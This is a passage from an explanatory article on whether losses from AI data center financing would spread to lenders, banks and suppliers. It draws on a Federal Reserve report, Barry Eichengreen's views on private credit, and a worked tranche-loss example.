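OpenAI's ability to pay is the weakest part of the case for the financing, because it depends on years of rapid revenue growth.

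### Would losses spread to lenders and suppliers?

The Federal Reserve's November report was its first to examine data center financing in detail, according to *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The Fed found that Nvidia and six other large technology companies have more than $3 trillion of obligations that don't appear as debt on their balance sheets. More than $1 trillion of this is for leases that haven't started yet. The other $2 trillion or more consists of residual value guarantees and contracts that require a customer to pay whether or not it uses the service.

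These are maximum amounts, spread over many years, and the Fed warns against comparing them directly with debt. The total runs through the second quarter of 2026, so it probably excludes the August guarantee. At $105 billion, that guarantee would equal about 3.5 percent of the total, and a $350 billion chip commitment would equal less than 12 percent. A default in Ohio would be very large for a single project, but it would probably threaten the wider financial system only if other AI projects failed too.

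The Fed's description of chipmakers is close to the circularity objection. It reports that chipmakers often guarantee the resale value of their GPUs and also buy shares in their customers, so a downturn could hurt them far more than their reported debts suggest.

High-yield bond funds, life insurers and private debt funds hold the riskier parts of data center debt. The economist Barry Eichengreen worries more about these lenders than about a fall in technology shares. According to his *After the AI Bubble Bursts* (2026), pension funds, insurers and university endowments supply most of the money for private credit (loans made outside banks and public bond markets). Banks lend to the private credit funds and accept the funds' loans as collateral, so a bank could lose money on an AI data center it never financed directly.

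Eichengreen also warns that nobody knows enough about who holds the middle layer of this debt. Arrangers often divide debt into layers, called tranches, with the safest repaid first. Suppose a vehicle owes $7 billion to senior lenders and $3 billion to middle-tranche lenders, and the chips and remaining rent bring in only $8 billion after a default. The senior lenders lose nothing, while the middle-tranche lenders lose $2 billion, two-thirds of their money. If the vehicle recovers only $6.5 billion, the middle-tranche lenders lose everything and the senior lenders lose $500 million.

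If investors don't know who holds the middle tranches, they may sell the debt or shares of every fund that might hold them. Michael Barr, a Fed governor, said the lack of information could make selloffs worse. Some funds are already under pressure. Business development companies, which lend to smaller firms, were limiting withdrawals even before any large AI default.

The largest US banks have close to $1 trillion of exposure to technology companies, data center developers, private credit funds and utilities. Much of that is to strong companies that would survive an OpenAI default, and US banks report capital near record highs, so they could probably absorb losses from the Ohio data center alone. A general AI slump would be much harder because it would hit many of these borrowers at once. Of the 23 market participants the Fed surveyed in September and October, 87 percent named AI as a significant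 risk to the financial system, up from 50 percent in May. The survey shows that this worry has become common, but the sample is too small to measure how likely a crisis is.

If OpenAI and other customers cut their orders, Nvidia would still have $390 billion of purchase commitments, and would have to accept parts it didn't need, pay to cancel them or persuade its suppliers to wait. Cisco, a large network equipment maker, wrote off more than $2 billion of excess inventory in 2001 after telecom orders collapsed. Nvidia could afford a much larger write-off, but some of its suppliers have expanded to meet its orders and would be left with idle factories.

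If outside investors provided the $350 billion for the Ohio chips without Nvidia's support, the sales would be better evidence of demand than if Nvidia provided the money itself. But insurers, pension funds and other lenders would then take the losses from a default, much of which Nvidia's cash and profits would have absorbed if it had financed the chips.
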